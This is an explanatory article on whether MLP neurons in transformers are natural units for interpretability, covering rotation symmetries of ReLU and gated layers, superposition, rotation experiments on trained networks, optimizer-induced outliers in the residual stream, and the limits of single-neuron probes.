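# Are MLP neurons natural units of analysis? Privileged bases, gated layers and the limits of per-neuron probes

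## Neurons, gated layers and what "privileged" means

Transformers, the neural networks behind nearly all current language models, turn text into a sequence of vectors, one for each token (a word or a piece of one). Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, followed by a feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each token's vector separately. Both blocks read from a running vector, the residual stream, and add their results back into it. The MLP expands the vector it reads into a longer list of numbers, puts those numbers through a simple nonlinear operation, and compresses them again. The entries of the longer list are the layer's hidden units, or neurons.

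Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse engineer what a trained network computes. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, describe the goal as an account that might be as explicit as pseudocode. Such an account must include the MLPs, since they hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). It also needs units of analysis, and neurons are the obvious candidates because they are already part of the model and finding them requires no extra training.

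Researchers, though, want to find features, which are properties of the input that the network represents or computes with, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural. Whether features line up with neurons depends partly on the mathematics of the layer and partly on what training produces, so the mathematics alone cannot settle the question.

### Ordinary and gated layers

An ordinary MLP layer computes

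MLP(x) = W2·σ(W1·x)

where x is the vector from the residual stream and σ is the activation function, which acts on each entry separately. (Biases make no difference to the argument and stay out of the formulas here.) W1 has one row for each neuron and W2 has one column for each neuron. Neuron j takes the dot product of x with its row, passes the result through σ, and so gets its activation; the layer then adds column j to the residual stream, multiplied by that activation. The output is just the sum of these contributions. A common choice of σ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. GELU is a smoother function of roughly the same shape.

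A gated layer, or gated linear unit (GLU), computes

GLU(x) = Wdown(σ(Wgate·x) ⊙ (Wup·x))

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each neuron now has two input rows. One belongs to the gate branch, σ(Wgate·x), and the other to the up branch, Wup·x, which has no activation function. The activation of a gated neuron is the product of the two branches, and it can be positive or negative, whereas a ReLU neuron never goes below zero.

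The variants differ in σ. SwiGLU uses z·sigmoid(z), known as Swish or SiLU; GEGLU uses GELU; and a bilinear layer omits σ and multiplies two linear projections. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) put each of them into the feed-forward layers of T5, a Google text-to-text model, and measured log-perplexity on held-out text (lower is better). After 524,288 training steps, the ReLU model scored 1.677, the bilinear model 1.648, SwiGLU 1.636 and GEGLU 1.633. A gated layer has three weight matrices where an ordinary one has two, so Shazeer cut the number of neurons per layer from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the models the same size. A gated model sized this way has a third fewer neurons than its ordinary counterpart, which matters when comparing what their neurons do.

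Shazeer offered no explanation for the gains and credited them to "divine benevolence". *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a partial explanation. It analyses two-layer networks in a simplified, mathematically tractable regime and shows that gating makes the optimisation problem better conditioned, so the loss falls faster. In its experiments, the gap between training and test loss stayed about the same. Neither paper's case for gating depends on whether people can interpret the neurons.

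Gating is now standard, at least among models whose designs are public. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) traces the spread of SwiGLU through the PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen families, and *Prox* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral as representative models that use it. *Merging Feed-Forward Sublayers for Compressed Transformers* (2025) adds OLMo. However, much of the vocabulary about neurons comes from earlier work on ungated layers with ReLU or GELU.

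### The rotation test

A hidden layer with 2,048 neurons produces a point in a 2,048-dimensional space, which has infinitely many coordinate systems. In the neuron basis, each axis is a single neuron. We can test whether the architecture makes this basis special by rotating the hidden space and checking whether the weights on either side can absorb the rotation.

Suppose the layer had no activation function, so that its output was W2·W1·x. Pick any rotation R, replace W1 with R·W1, and replace W2 with W2·R⁻¹. The output becomes

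(W2·R⁻¹)·(R·W1)·x = W2·W1·x

which is what it was before, for every x. Yet the hidden vector has changed from h to R·h, and each hidden unit now holds a mixture of what several units held before. No experiment on the network's behaviour could tell which version has the "real" units. To ask what unit 7 means in such a layer is to ask about an accident of bookkeeping.

An elementwise activation function removes this freedom. After the same change of weights, the layer computes W2·R⁻¹·σ(R·W1·x), and the rotation cancels only if R⁻¹·σ(R·z) equals σ(z) for every z. This fails, for example, when two ReLU neurons have inputs z = (1, −1) and R is a 45-degree anticlockwise rotation. The rotation turns z into (√2, 0), ReLU leaves that unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1), whereas applying ReLU directly to z gives (1, 0).

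A symmetry has to hold for every input, so one failure rules it out. For some inputs, though, the order of rotation and ReLU makes no difference. The vector (3, 1), for example, rotates to about (1.41, 2.83), and ReLU leaves both vectors unchanged because all their entries are positive. Where all the neurons involved stay positive, a ReLU layer is linear and its axes are not special. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes a small ReLU network whose task did not need the nonlinearity. When the hidden layer had a bias, training pushed all the biases up until the neurons behaved linearly. How much the axes matter to a particular network therefore depends on how much the network uses its nonlinearity.

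Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, made the test exact. For a given activation function σ, they collected every invertible matrix A that has a matrix B with σ(A·z) = B·σ(z) for all z. These are the linear changes before the activation function that a linear change after it can undo. If σ is the identity, every invertible matrix qualifies. If σ is ReLU, only reorderings of the neurons combined with positive rescalings qualify. They also proved that the ReLU symmetries are exactly the linear maps that send the set of positive neuron axes to itself, and that any other finite set of rays that all these symmetries preserve must also lie along the neuron axes, in the positive or negative direction. So one can recover the neuron basis from the symmetries alone. Godfrey and colleagues suggested that this might justify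 studying individual neurons, but only in layers with certain activation functions.

The up branch of a gated layer has no activation function, but it still isn't free to rotate, because elementwise multiplication alone breaks the symmetry. The operation ⊙ multiplies each entry of one vector by the same entry of the other, and a rotation changes which quantities are multiplied together. For example, if the gate branch is g = (1, 1) and the up branch is u = (1, −1), with no activation function on either, their product is (1, −1). If both are first rotated by 45 degrees, g becomes (0, √2) and u becomes (√2, 0), so their product is (0, 0), and no rotation can turn that back into (1, −1).

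Rotating only the up branch does not avoid the problem in general. It would with g = (1, 1), since multiplying by ones changes nothing. But with g = (1, 0), the product g ⊙ u is (1, 0), while rotating u, multiplying by g and rotating back gives (1, −1). These results match the ReLU example because ReLU multiplies each entry by a gate that is 1 when the entry is positive and 0 when it is not. The symmetry in the up branch breaks because the gate takes different values on different neurons.

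### What a gated layer leaves free

Two kinds of change to a gated layer's weights leave its function unchanged. The first is reordering the neurons, with the gate rows, up rows and down columns all permuted together; *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) states this for SwiGLU in the notation used here. The second is multiplying a single neuron's up row by any nonzero number c and dividing its down column by c. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, write this as an invertible diagonal matrix inserted between the two projections. The diagonal entries can be negative, so flipping the signs of both the up row and the down column is allowed.

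The gate row in a SwiGLU layer cannot be rescaled this way, because doubling the input to SiLU does not double its output. An input of 1 gives about 0.73, while an input of 2 gives about 1.76. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) contrasts this with a ReLU layer, where a positive factor can be moved between the input row and the output column. For GELU without a gate, *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) finds that neurons can only be reordered. A bilinear layer has no activation function on the gate, so the scaling argument applies to both branches.

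| Hidden layer | Changes to the hidden units that the weights can absorb |
|---|---|
| No activation function | Any invertible linear map, rotations included |
| ReLU | Reordering; rescaling by positive factors |
| GELU | Reordering |
| SwiGLU, GEGLU | Reordering; rescaling the up branch by any nonzero factor |
| Bilinear | Reordering; rescaling either branch by any nonzero factor |

Apart from the first row, nothing in the table mixes one neuron with another, so a gated layer has distinguished axes just as a ReLU layer does. But a gated neuron can be rescaled by a constant c without changing the model, so the sign of its activation means nothing by itself. Setting c = −1, for example, turns a neuron that goes positive on plural subjects and pushes towards "are" into one that goes negative on plural subjects and has the opposite down column, with the same effect on the output. The size of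 an activation also means little until you multiply it by the length of the down column. Gradients with respect to the weights depend on c too. As *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out, increasing c shrinks the gradient on the up row and enlarges the gradient on the down column, although the model is the same.

Engineers often ignore this and still get good results. Liu and colleagues ranked neurons by the absolute size of their activations, kept the top 30% for each token, and found that perplexity rose by less than 3% in most of the models they tried. Presumably training leaves the scales of different neurons roughly comparable, though the formula does not require this. Scores that do not depend on the scale factor c are safer. One example is Fourier concentration, the share of a signal's spectral power that lies at its strongest frequency. Rescaling multiplies all the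 power by the same factor, so this share stays the same.

### Where the term comes from

Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the term "privileged basis" in 2021. They called a basis privileged when something in the architecture, such as a sparse activation function like ReLU, encourages features to align with its dimensions. In a transformer, they considered the bases of tokens, attention patterns and MLP activations privileged. They did not consider the residual stream's basis privileged, because every block reads from the stream and writes to it through linear maps, so one could rotate the stream and all of those maps together without changing the model's behavior.

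The definition combines an asymmetry in the architecture with an encouragement for features to align with the axes. The rotation test establishes the asymmetry. The encouragement is a claim about training, so it needs an explanation of why a network would do better with its features on the axes. For ReLU, a plausible explanation is that a neuron carrying a single feature can use its threshold to cut off small amounts of noise from everything else. It is less clear what an elementwise product encourages. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) nevertheless applies the term "privileged" to the MLP activations of Llama 3.1, a gated model, because an elementwise nonlinearity acts on them. This is correct as a claim about asymmetry, but the encouragement is a hypothesis, and the paper presents it as one.

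In 2022, Elhage and colleagues cautioned that a privileged basis "doesn't guarantee that features will be basis-aligned". A feature is basis-aligned when one neuron carries it, rather than a combination of several. Later citations often omit this caution. Elhage and colleagues treated a privileged basis as the minimum condition for asking whether features are basis-aligned, and proposed reserving the word "neuron" for the axes of such a basis.

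### Superposition, and ways of looking past single neurons

Their main reason for caution was superposition, the storing of more features than there are neurons. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore give each of many features its own direction, with some interference when several are active at once. Interference is rare if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because few are then active together. Under superposition some neurons have to be polysemantic, responding to several unrelated things, rather than monosemantic, responding to only one. Bereska and Gavves give the example of a neuron that fires for pictures of cats and for pictures of cars.

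Features can fail to line up with individual neurons for reasons other than superposition. Bereska and Gavves list the possibility that a network has enough neurons for all its features and gives them orthogonal directions, but those directions happen to be combinations of neurons. They also mention the hypothesis that noise during training, such as dropout, which randomly switches off neurons, favours redundant copies of a feature in several places. Examining one confusing neuron is not enough to tell which of these explanations applies.

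Linear probes are one of several tools that don't assume features align with individual neurons. A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression trained to read a variable from a layer's activations h, using a vector w such that w·h tracks the variable. Rotating the activations doesn't change what the probe can detect, because (R·w)·(R·h) = w·h for any rotation R. Linear probes are therefore good at detecting whether a layer contains information, but without a further restriction on w they can't show whether that information lies along a neuron's axis. A per-neuron probe is any test that scores neurons one at a time against a variable. Its results depend on the axes, so it can detect alignment, but it can miss a signal that several neurons carry together.

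A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not require anyone to name the variable in advance. It is a second network, trained to rewrite activations as a sparse combination of learned directions, which can point anywhere and usually far outnumber the layer's neurons. In the version that Arora and colleagues describe, the encoder computes ReLU(Wenc·(h − b) + benc), and each entry of the result is the strength of one direction. However, an SAE requires extra training and reconstructs the original activations only approximately, so an explanation built on it includes an error term that nobody can interpret.

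These methods describe what activations correlate with or how one might rewrite them. Researchers use ablation to test whether the model depends on a component. They replace the component's activation with zero, or with its average over many inputs, and see what the model can no longer do.

### Four claims under one word

Someone who calls neurons a privileged basis and then analyses them may be making as many as four claims: that the architecture singles out the neuron axes, that learned features align with those axes, that a person can understand single neurons, and that a few neurons are enough to control some behaviour.

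The claim about architecture follows from algebra alone, for both gated and ordinary layers, and doesn't depend on training. Even a network with random weights has a privileged basis.

Alignment also depends on the training data. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues trained a network to pass ten features through five ReLU neurons and reconstruct them. They varied how often each feature was present but kept the architecture fixed, so the basis was equally privileged throughout. When features were present at least half of the time, each neuron carried a single feature. As features became rarer, more neurons carried several. Once each feature was present in 4% of inputs or fewer, every feature was spread over a pair of neurons, and no neuron carried only one feature. The exact thresholds mean little, because the networks were very small and Elhage and colleagues picked the best of 1,000 training runs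 for each setting. The experiment is still strong evidence that a privileged basis doesn't guarantee that features align with neurons.

Conversely, the architecture gives the residual stream no privileged basis, yet its axes are special in trained transformers. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, also from Anthropic, ruled out layer normalisation and the limited precision of computer arithmetic as causes. It tentatively attributed the effect to Adam, a standard optimisation algorithm that normalises the updates to each dimension separately. So the architecture alone doesn't determine which axes matter in a trained network, or whether features align with them. Experiments that rotate trained networks test alignment more directly. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (Smithline and Mascioli, 2026) reports that in small transformers, gating moves learned structure off individual neurons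 but keeps it in the layer.

Whether a person can understand a neuron is a separate question from whether it aligns with a feature. In 2021 Elhage and colleagues had expected MLP neurons to be understandable, since the activation function should favour alignment and there are typically four times as many neurons as residual-stream dimensions. They found it hard even to form hypotheses about most of them. The exceptions were about 5% of the way through the model, where neurons often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. A neuron that nobody can interpret may still align with a single feature. For example, a network that predicts how proteins fold might devote one neuron to a chemical regularity that no chemist has noticed. Conversely, the neuron for cats and cars responds to two features that are easy to name, but neither is aligned with it because they share the neuron.

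Control is the least demanding test of whether individual neurons are meaningful. In *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), setting 28 neurons to zero in one gated layer of a Llama model, about 0.2% of the layer, cut its accuracy at addition from 95% to 24%. Ablating all the other neurons in the layer left accuracy at 86%. Arora and colleagues report that a circuit of about a hundred neurons is enough to control subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Both results show that the relevant computation uses few neurons, which would be false if the model spread every feature across a whole layer. Neither result requires each neuron to stand for something. A feature spread evenly across ten neurons would still give a tiny circuit in a model with hundreds of thousands of them, and a test that scored the ten one at a time could easily miss it.

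## Rotation tests in trained networks

If training uses the axes that the architecture singles out, those axes should differ measurably from random directions. The earliest experiments on this used image classifiers, because people can quickly see what a group of images has in common. Most of these networks are convolutional. Each hidden unit applies one small filter at every position in the image, so its activation is a map. An elementwise activation function follows, so the units form a privileged basis, as the neurons of an MLP layer do.

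### Top images and labelled concepts

In *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found the images that most activated single units in a hidden layer. They then ranked images by v·h, where h is the layer's vector of activations and v is a random direction. They did this for a network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and for AlexNet, a photograph classifier. The top images for a random direction seemed to share a theme as clearly as those for a single unit. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that in the high layers the space as a whole carries the meaning and individual units have no special role.

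The evidence was a set of image panels judged by eye, with no score. This is a weak test because people who look for a common theme in a handful of images will usually find one.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, reached the opposite conclusion with a numerical score. They assembled a dataset with labels for 1,197 visual concepts, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each unit, they set a threshold that its activation exceeded at 0.5% of all positions in the dataset. They then compared the region above the threshold with the labeled region for each concept, using intersection over union (IoU), the area in both regions divided by the area in either. A unit counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if the IoU was above 0.04. A layer's score was the number of different concepts that had a detector.

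Network Dissection measured how well individual units matched labelled visual concepts in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise 205 kinds of scene. It then applied a random rotation Q to the layer's 256-dimensional activation vector h and scored the 256 coordinates of Q·h in the same way. The rotated layer had detectors for 80% fewer concepts. With fractional powers of Q, which rotate the layer only part of the way, the number of concepts fell as the rotation grew. If most directions in the space matched some concept, the number would have stayed about the same.

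A longer follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and the other on objects. The number of detectors dropped in both networks, and it dropped further in the scene network, which had more detectors before rotation.

The follow-up also contains an example that explains the disagreement with Szegedy and colleagues. The top images for one direction in the rotated layer consistently showed heads, and by eye the direction looked as good as a single unit, but its overlap with the label "head" over the whole dataset was lower. Top images come only from the extreme end of a direction's range. An image probably reaches that end because several units with large weights in v are strongly active at once, and images that share those units tend to look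 alike. The IoU score uses far more of the data, and it falls when a direction misses the concept or is active where the concept is absent.

A unit needs an overlap of only 4% to count as a detector, which is a lenient standard, although Bau and colleagues found that other thresholds left the ranking of networks unchanged. A unit that responds cleanly to something outside the list of 1,197 concepts still scores badly. Each unit keeps only its best label, so a polysemantic unit can also count as a detector. The 80% drop is good evidence that the units match human concepts far better than random directions do, but it doesn't show that each unit carries one feature.

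Random directions are also a weak baseline. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) compared single units with directions fitted to the data. They used an early layer with 256 units from a ResNet50, a deeper convolutional network, trained on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset. They grouped the layer's activations into 256 clusters and used the clusters to define directions. They scored each direction by how similar its five top images were to one another, using a similarity metric that agreed moderately well with human judgments in early layers. The cluster directions scored higher than the units. Like Szegedy and colleagues, they looked only at top images, so the result has some of the same weakness. Still, the unit axes could be much better than random directions and much worse than the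 best available ones.

How well units match concepts also depends on training choices unrelated to the activation function. When Bau and colleagues added batch normalisation, which standardises each unit's activations during training, the number of matched concepts fell sharply, while accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%. They guessed that normalising the activations makes it easier for training to rotate a layer's axes.

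### Which side of the activation function

Zhou and colleagues tested whether rotating a layer's output would hurt the rest of the network. They froze the convolutional layers of an AlexNet trained on scenes, rotated their output, and retrained the layers above from scratch. Accuracy was 51.7%, compared with 51.9% when they retrained without the rotation. This is expected because they applied the rotation after the activation function, and the next layer begins with a linear map, which can undo a rotation.

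Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, applied the rotation before the activation function rather than after it. They started with a small convolutional network that classified CIFAR-10 images with 92% accuracy. They multiplied the first layer's pre-activations, z, by a random rotation, O, then froze that layer and retrained everything above it. They repeated this for each layer in turn, moving upwards. Each frozen layer then computed σ(O·z) instead of σ(z), so the activation function acted on mixtures of the learned pre-activations.

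Even after retraining, errors rose substantially, and more so as the rotations reached later layers. The increase was about as large as when Brown and colleagues replaced the same layers with random weights and never trained them. Rotating and freezing only one layer at a time also increased errors, again more so in deeper layers. In this network, a trained layer evidently helps mostly by feeding the right combinations to the activation function.

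That shows the unit axes matter to the network's function, which algebra alone can't establish. A network can have a privileged basis and barely use it, like the toy model whose biases rose until its neurons behaved linearly. But the experiment doesn't show what any unit represents, because rotation would presumably do just as much harm if every unit computed a useful mixture of five features.

### Whether separate runs choose the same units

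Brown and colleagues also asked whether two networks with the same architecture and data, but different random starting weights, end up with the same units. Since the order of the units is arbitrary, they searched for the one-to-one matching between the two networks' units with the highest total covariance. They call the result permutation correlation. A value near 1 would mean the networks were nearly reorderings of each other.

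Earlier work had given some reason to expect this, because reordering the units of one wide network to match another and then averaging their weights often produces a network that performs nearly as well as the originals. Brown and colleagues confirmed that the loss from averaging shrinks as width grows, in networks up to 32 times the standard width, but permutation correlation stayed almost constant and well short of 1. Averaging also became less harmful with width when they skipped the reordering, and when they averaged a trained network with a random one. Wide networks seem to better tolerate noise, which in this case comes from the other network.

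In all but the narrowest networks, two *untrained* networks had a higher permutation correlation than two trained ones. But when Brown and colleagues copied the first two blocks of one network into another, froze them, and trained the remaining layers from a new random start, the later layers of the two networks matched much more closely. This happened both in a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and in a vision transformer on ImageNet.

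Runs can disagree with each other even if features align with units within each run. Two networks could both represent single features in single units, but represent different features or divide the same ones differently. Bau and colleagues had found that separate runs of AlexNet produced similar *numbers* of concept detectors, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't confirm it. The result does show that, at least for these vision models, a catalogue of units from one run can't be expected to carry over to the next.

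### Moving the privileged directions

In all these networks the privileged basis was also the ordinary coordinate system in which the computer stores the activations. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, separated the two by changing the activation function. An ordinary tanh layer applies tanh, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, to each coordinate of a vector. Bird instead chose another set of perpendicular directions b₁, …, bₙ and applied tanh along those:

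σ(x) = Σ tanh(x·bᵢ) bᵢ

The architecture now singles out the directions bᵢ, and the stored coordinates have no special role in the activation function. If the activation function causes the alignment, the activations should align with the bᵢ.

To test whether activations cluster around privileged directions, Bird took a pair of these directions and swept a narrow cone, the "spotlight", through the plane containing them. At each angle he measured the share of activation vectors inside the cone. This share peaks every 90 degrees if the activations cluster around the privileged directions, and stays flat if the activations have no preferred direction. He repeated the sweep for every pair.

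The networks were small autoencoders, which compress an image into a short vector and then reconstruct it. In the main example, the short vector had 24 dimensions and the cone reached about 26 degrees from its centre. There was almost no signal before training, but afterwards the count rose and fell in step with the privileged directions, and in some planes the peaks contained around 90% of the dataset. In a smaller network, Bird also swept the cone through planes of the stored coordinates and planes of a random basis, but neither gave a comparable signal.

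Bird removed several other possible causes of alignment. In the main example, no activation function came before the measured layer, so the vectors' positions had to come from the learned weights rather than from tanh mechanically pushing them into place. The networks had no normalisation layers. The task was reconstruction, which avoids the fixed output axes that class labels would impose. Bird trained with momentum gradient descent, an optimizer that treats all directions alike. This is the closest the literature comes to directly testing the second half of the original definition of a privileged basis, which claims that asymmetry in the architecture encourages alignment.

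The effect was less consistent elsewhere. Some larger autoencoders showed a signal only with a wider cone, which implies looser clustering. When Bird gave the activation function n + 1 evenly spaced directions in n dimensions, activations in the small networks lay as far from the privileged directions as possible, while those in the large networks aligned with them. Bird calls the pattern in the small networks anti-alignment and suggests that it may give a network more distinct positions for its representations. With n perpendicular axes, for example, there are 2n directions along the axes, counting both signs, but 2ⁿ diagonal directions between them.

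These results are also hard to read as evidence about features, because the method measures the direction of the whole activation vector. Suppose that two features each have their own neuron and both are equally active. The vector then lies 45 degrees from both axes, outside the 26-degree cone around either, so the method counts it as anti-aligned even though both features are perfectly basis-aligned. A strong peak on the axes therefore requires one neuron to dominate on most inputs, which is plausible in a layer of 24 neurons but hard to imagine in one with thousands.

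Bird also tried to interpret a few hand-picked privileged directions. One was strongly negative for ships and aeroplanes and positive for frogs, horses and deer, which he interpreted as a contrast between woodland and sky or water. He interpreted another as an eye detector, partly because it responded to cars, whose headlights look a little like eyes. He describes these readings as subjective and preliminary, and they should carry little weight.

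### Special axes in the residual stream

The axes of a transformer's residual stream turn out to be special, although nothing in the architecture favors them. Earlier researchers had noticed that a few coordinates of the stream take values up to 20 times larger than any others. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah reproduced the effect in a model with 200 million parameters and a 1,280-dimensional stream. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 dimensions reached extreme values.

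They chose kurtosis as their measure because it doesn't require a cut-off for "extreme". They treated the coordinates of the stream for a single token as a sample of 1,280 numbers. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the numbers' distance from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. The fourth power gives great weight to the largest distances. For numbers drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, kurtosis is 3. If only one coordinate were nonzero, it would be close to 1,280.

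The coordinates of a random direction in a high-dimensional space look like draws from a Gaussian. If every feature has a random direction, the stream is a sum of such vectors, and sums of independent Gaussians are also Gaussian. A stream without special axes should therefore have a kurtosis of about 3, the value for a Gaussian. The measured kurtosis was far higher than 3 in the model's own coordinates and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation of the same activations.

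High kurtosis means that the axes are special, but a kurtosis of 3 doesn't prove that they aren't, because the features themselves could have Gaussian strengths. High kurtosis also doesn't mean that most features are basis-aligned, because a few very large coordinates are enough to produce it.

Elhage and colleagues then went through the possible causes:

- Layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each block, treats the axes slightly differently from their rotations. They replaced it with a version that does not, and the activations stayed just as heavy-tailed, or became more so.
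- Finite-precision arithmetic might favour keeping large and small values in separate coordinates. They rotated the finished model's weights at random, and the test loss, about 3.02, barely changed.
- Precision might still matter during training. They trained new models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the blocks, and these learned as well as the original.

The rotated training runs also suggest that special axes build up when many layers compute in the same coordinates. In one model, every block read the stream through the same rotation and wrote back through its inverse. The stream had a kurtosis of about 3, but the rotated vectors that the blocks received were as heavy-tailed as in the ordinary model. In another model, each read and each write had its own rotation, and the heavy tails almost vanished everywhere.

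That left the optimizer, Adam. Plain gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the gradient, so rotating the coordinates doesn't change the step it takes. Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient. For a gradient of (10, 1), gradient descent moves ten times as far along the first axis as along the second, while Adam's first step moves equally far along both. In coordinates rotated by 45 degrees, the same gradient is about (6.4, 7.8). Adam again moves equally far along both axes, but in the original coordinates that step is entirely along the first axis. Rotating the weights before training therefore leads Adam to a different model.

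Elhage and colleagues attributed the privileged basis to Adam only provisionally, because they had ruled out the other candidate causes but had not trained a model without Adam. In *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus (2024) trained the same 12-million-parameter transformer on simple children's stories twice, once with Adam and once with momentum gradient descent. They reported that excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed at about 0 with gradient descent. Gradient descent needed roughly 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, so few people would repeat the comparison on a large model. The experiment shows that Adam is necessary for the effect in this small model, but it does not explain what in Adam's updates concentrates large values on single axes.

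### Optimizers without the effect

Later work on larger models came mainly from researchers interested in compression. Storing activations as low-precision integers works badly when a few coordinates are huge, so they wanted to remove these outliers.

*Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) tested optimizers that rotate the weights into a learned coordinate system, apply an Adam-like update there, and rotate back. In a 125-million-parameter model, switching from AdamW (a common version of Adam) to one of these optimizers, SOAP, cut kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1 and slightly improved the model's predictions. The paper's kurtosis measure compares the typical sizes of coordinates across many inputs and has a minimum of 1, so these figures can't be compared with those above.

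He and colleagues also found that normalisation matters more than the Anthropic experiment might suggest. The simplified normalisation that Elhage and colleagues tested still had one adjustable scale. He and colleagues still saw large outliers when they used a version with no adjustable weights. But kurtosis under AdamW fell from 61.4 to 12.0 when they removed the standard normalisation layers and made other changes to keep training stable. The two findings are consistent if normalisation amplifies outliers without determining which axes they fall on.

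Muon, a newer optimizer, has no preferred axes. It writes the accumulated gradient of a weight matrix as UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain perpendicular directions and Σ contains their strengths, and then uses UVᵀ as the update, so rotating the gradient rotates the update in the same way. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Excess kurtosis was 1,818.56 with Adam and 361.35 with Muon on all the weights. It fell to 0.04 when they combined Muon with two architectural changes: normalisation with one shared scale instead of one per dimension, and a learned projection next to the embeddings to spread out large values. They still trained the embeddings with Adam to save time. A run of one trillion tokens also stayed free of outliers.

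Adam is the main cause of outliers in small models, but removing it isn't enough to prevent them in large ones. Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2026), in *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers*, point to residual connections. In a simplified mathematical model, a dense linear map averages over d coordinates and shrinks excess kurtosis by a factor of about d. A residual connection adds each coordinate back unmixed, which preserves existing unevenness. Their transformers without residual connections kept nearly Gaussian activations, provided they also used suitable initial weights and an optimizer from the same broad family as Muon. This may help explain why outliers grow when many layers share one set of coordinates.

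Switching optimizers for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, has little effect on activation kurtosis. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared Adam with Muon and reports lower kurtosis with Muon on four of eight benchmarks, slightly lower kurtosis with Adam on two, and near ties on the others. Small differences are not surprising, because fine-tuning starts from weights already shaped by earlier training.

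Large models now differ in their choice of optimizer. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 all used Muon for pretraining, so a finding about special axes in an Adam-trained residual stream may not hold for them. But in MLP layers the activation function breaks the symmetry under any optimizer, and Bird found alignment without Adam.

### Which of the four claims the tests support

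None of these experiments was needed to show that an architecture singles out its neuron axes, since algebra already settles that.

Bird's experiment tests most directly whether learned features align with the axes, because he moved the privileged directions and the activations moved with them, but it is also the furthest in scale from a language model. Brown and colleagues found that rotation caused damage, which supports the weaker conclusion that a network relies on its axes. High kurtosis shows alignment only for whatever produces the largest coordinates.

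Szegedy, Bau, Klindt and their colleagues mainly tested whether people can understand single units. Bau and colleagues have the strongest evidence that units are easier to understand than random directions, but Klindt and colleagues give a reason to doubt that units are the best choice.

None of these tests supports the claim that a few neurons can control a behaviour, since a rotation changes every unit in a layer at once. None of them included the hidden neurons of a gated MLP, where each activation is a product and it could be harder to match one neuron to one variable.

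## Probing one neuron and probing several

A probe can, within limits, locate a particular feature, which a rotation test can't do. To probe individual neurons for French, for example, a researcher runs the model on French and other text, records every neuron's activation, and checks how well each neuron separates the two. The Fourier scores in the modular addition experiments, described next, are also computed for one neuron at a time.

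A neuron that scores high separates the examples in that dataset. If every neuron scores low, the layer may lack the feature, or several neurons may represent it together.

### How much a single-neuron score can miss

Suppose a layer represents two independent quantities, t and r, with mean zero and equal variance. If one neuron's activation is t and another's is r, a per-neuron probe for t finds the first neuron immediately. But suppose training produces these activations instead:

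a₁ = (t + r)/√2  and  a₂ = (t − r)/√2

Each neuron still has the same variance as t, and its correlation with t is 1/√2. The share of variance explained is the square of the correlation, so each neuron explains half the variance of t. But a linear probe on both neurons recovers t exactly, because (a₁ + a₂)/√2 = t.

The same thing can happen with k neurons that carry t and k − 1 other independent quantities of equal variance. A rotation can give every neuron t/√k plus a mixture of the others. Each neuron then explains 1/k of the variance of t, while the sum of all k activations, divided by √k, is exactly t. With ten neurons, each explains 10%. If all the quantities are Gaussian, guessing whether t is positive from one of these ten neurons gives the right answer about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and most researchers would ignore a neuron with that accuracy.

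Under any rotation of these k quantities, the shares of t that the neurons explain add up to 1, so the best neuron explains at least 1/k. It explains exactly 1/k only when t is spread evenly across the neurons.

A linear probe on the whole layer avoids this problem. Its weights w can compensate for any invertible change of basis, just as they can for a rotation. If an invertible matrix A replaces the activations h with A·h, the new weights (A⁻¹)ᵀ·w give

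((A⁻¹)ᵀ·w)·(A·h) = w·h

so the best achievable score stays the same. (In practice, researchers often penalise large probe weights, which can make the score depend slightly on the basis.) Per-neuron scores have no such protection. In the two-neuron example, a 45-degree rotation changed the shares of t explained from 1 and 0 to 1/2 and 1/2.

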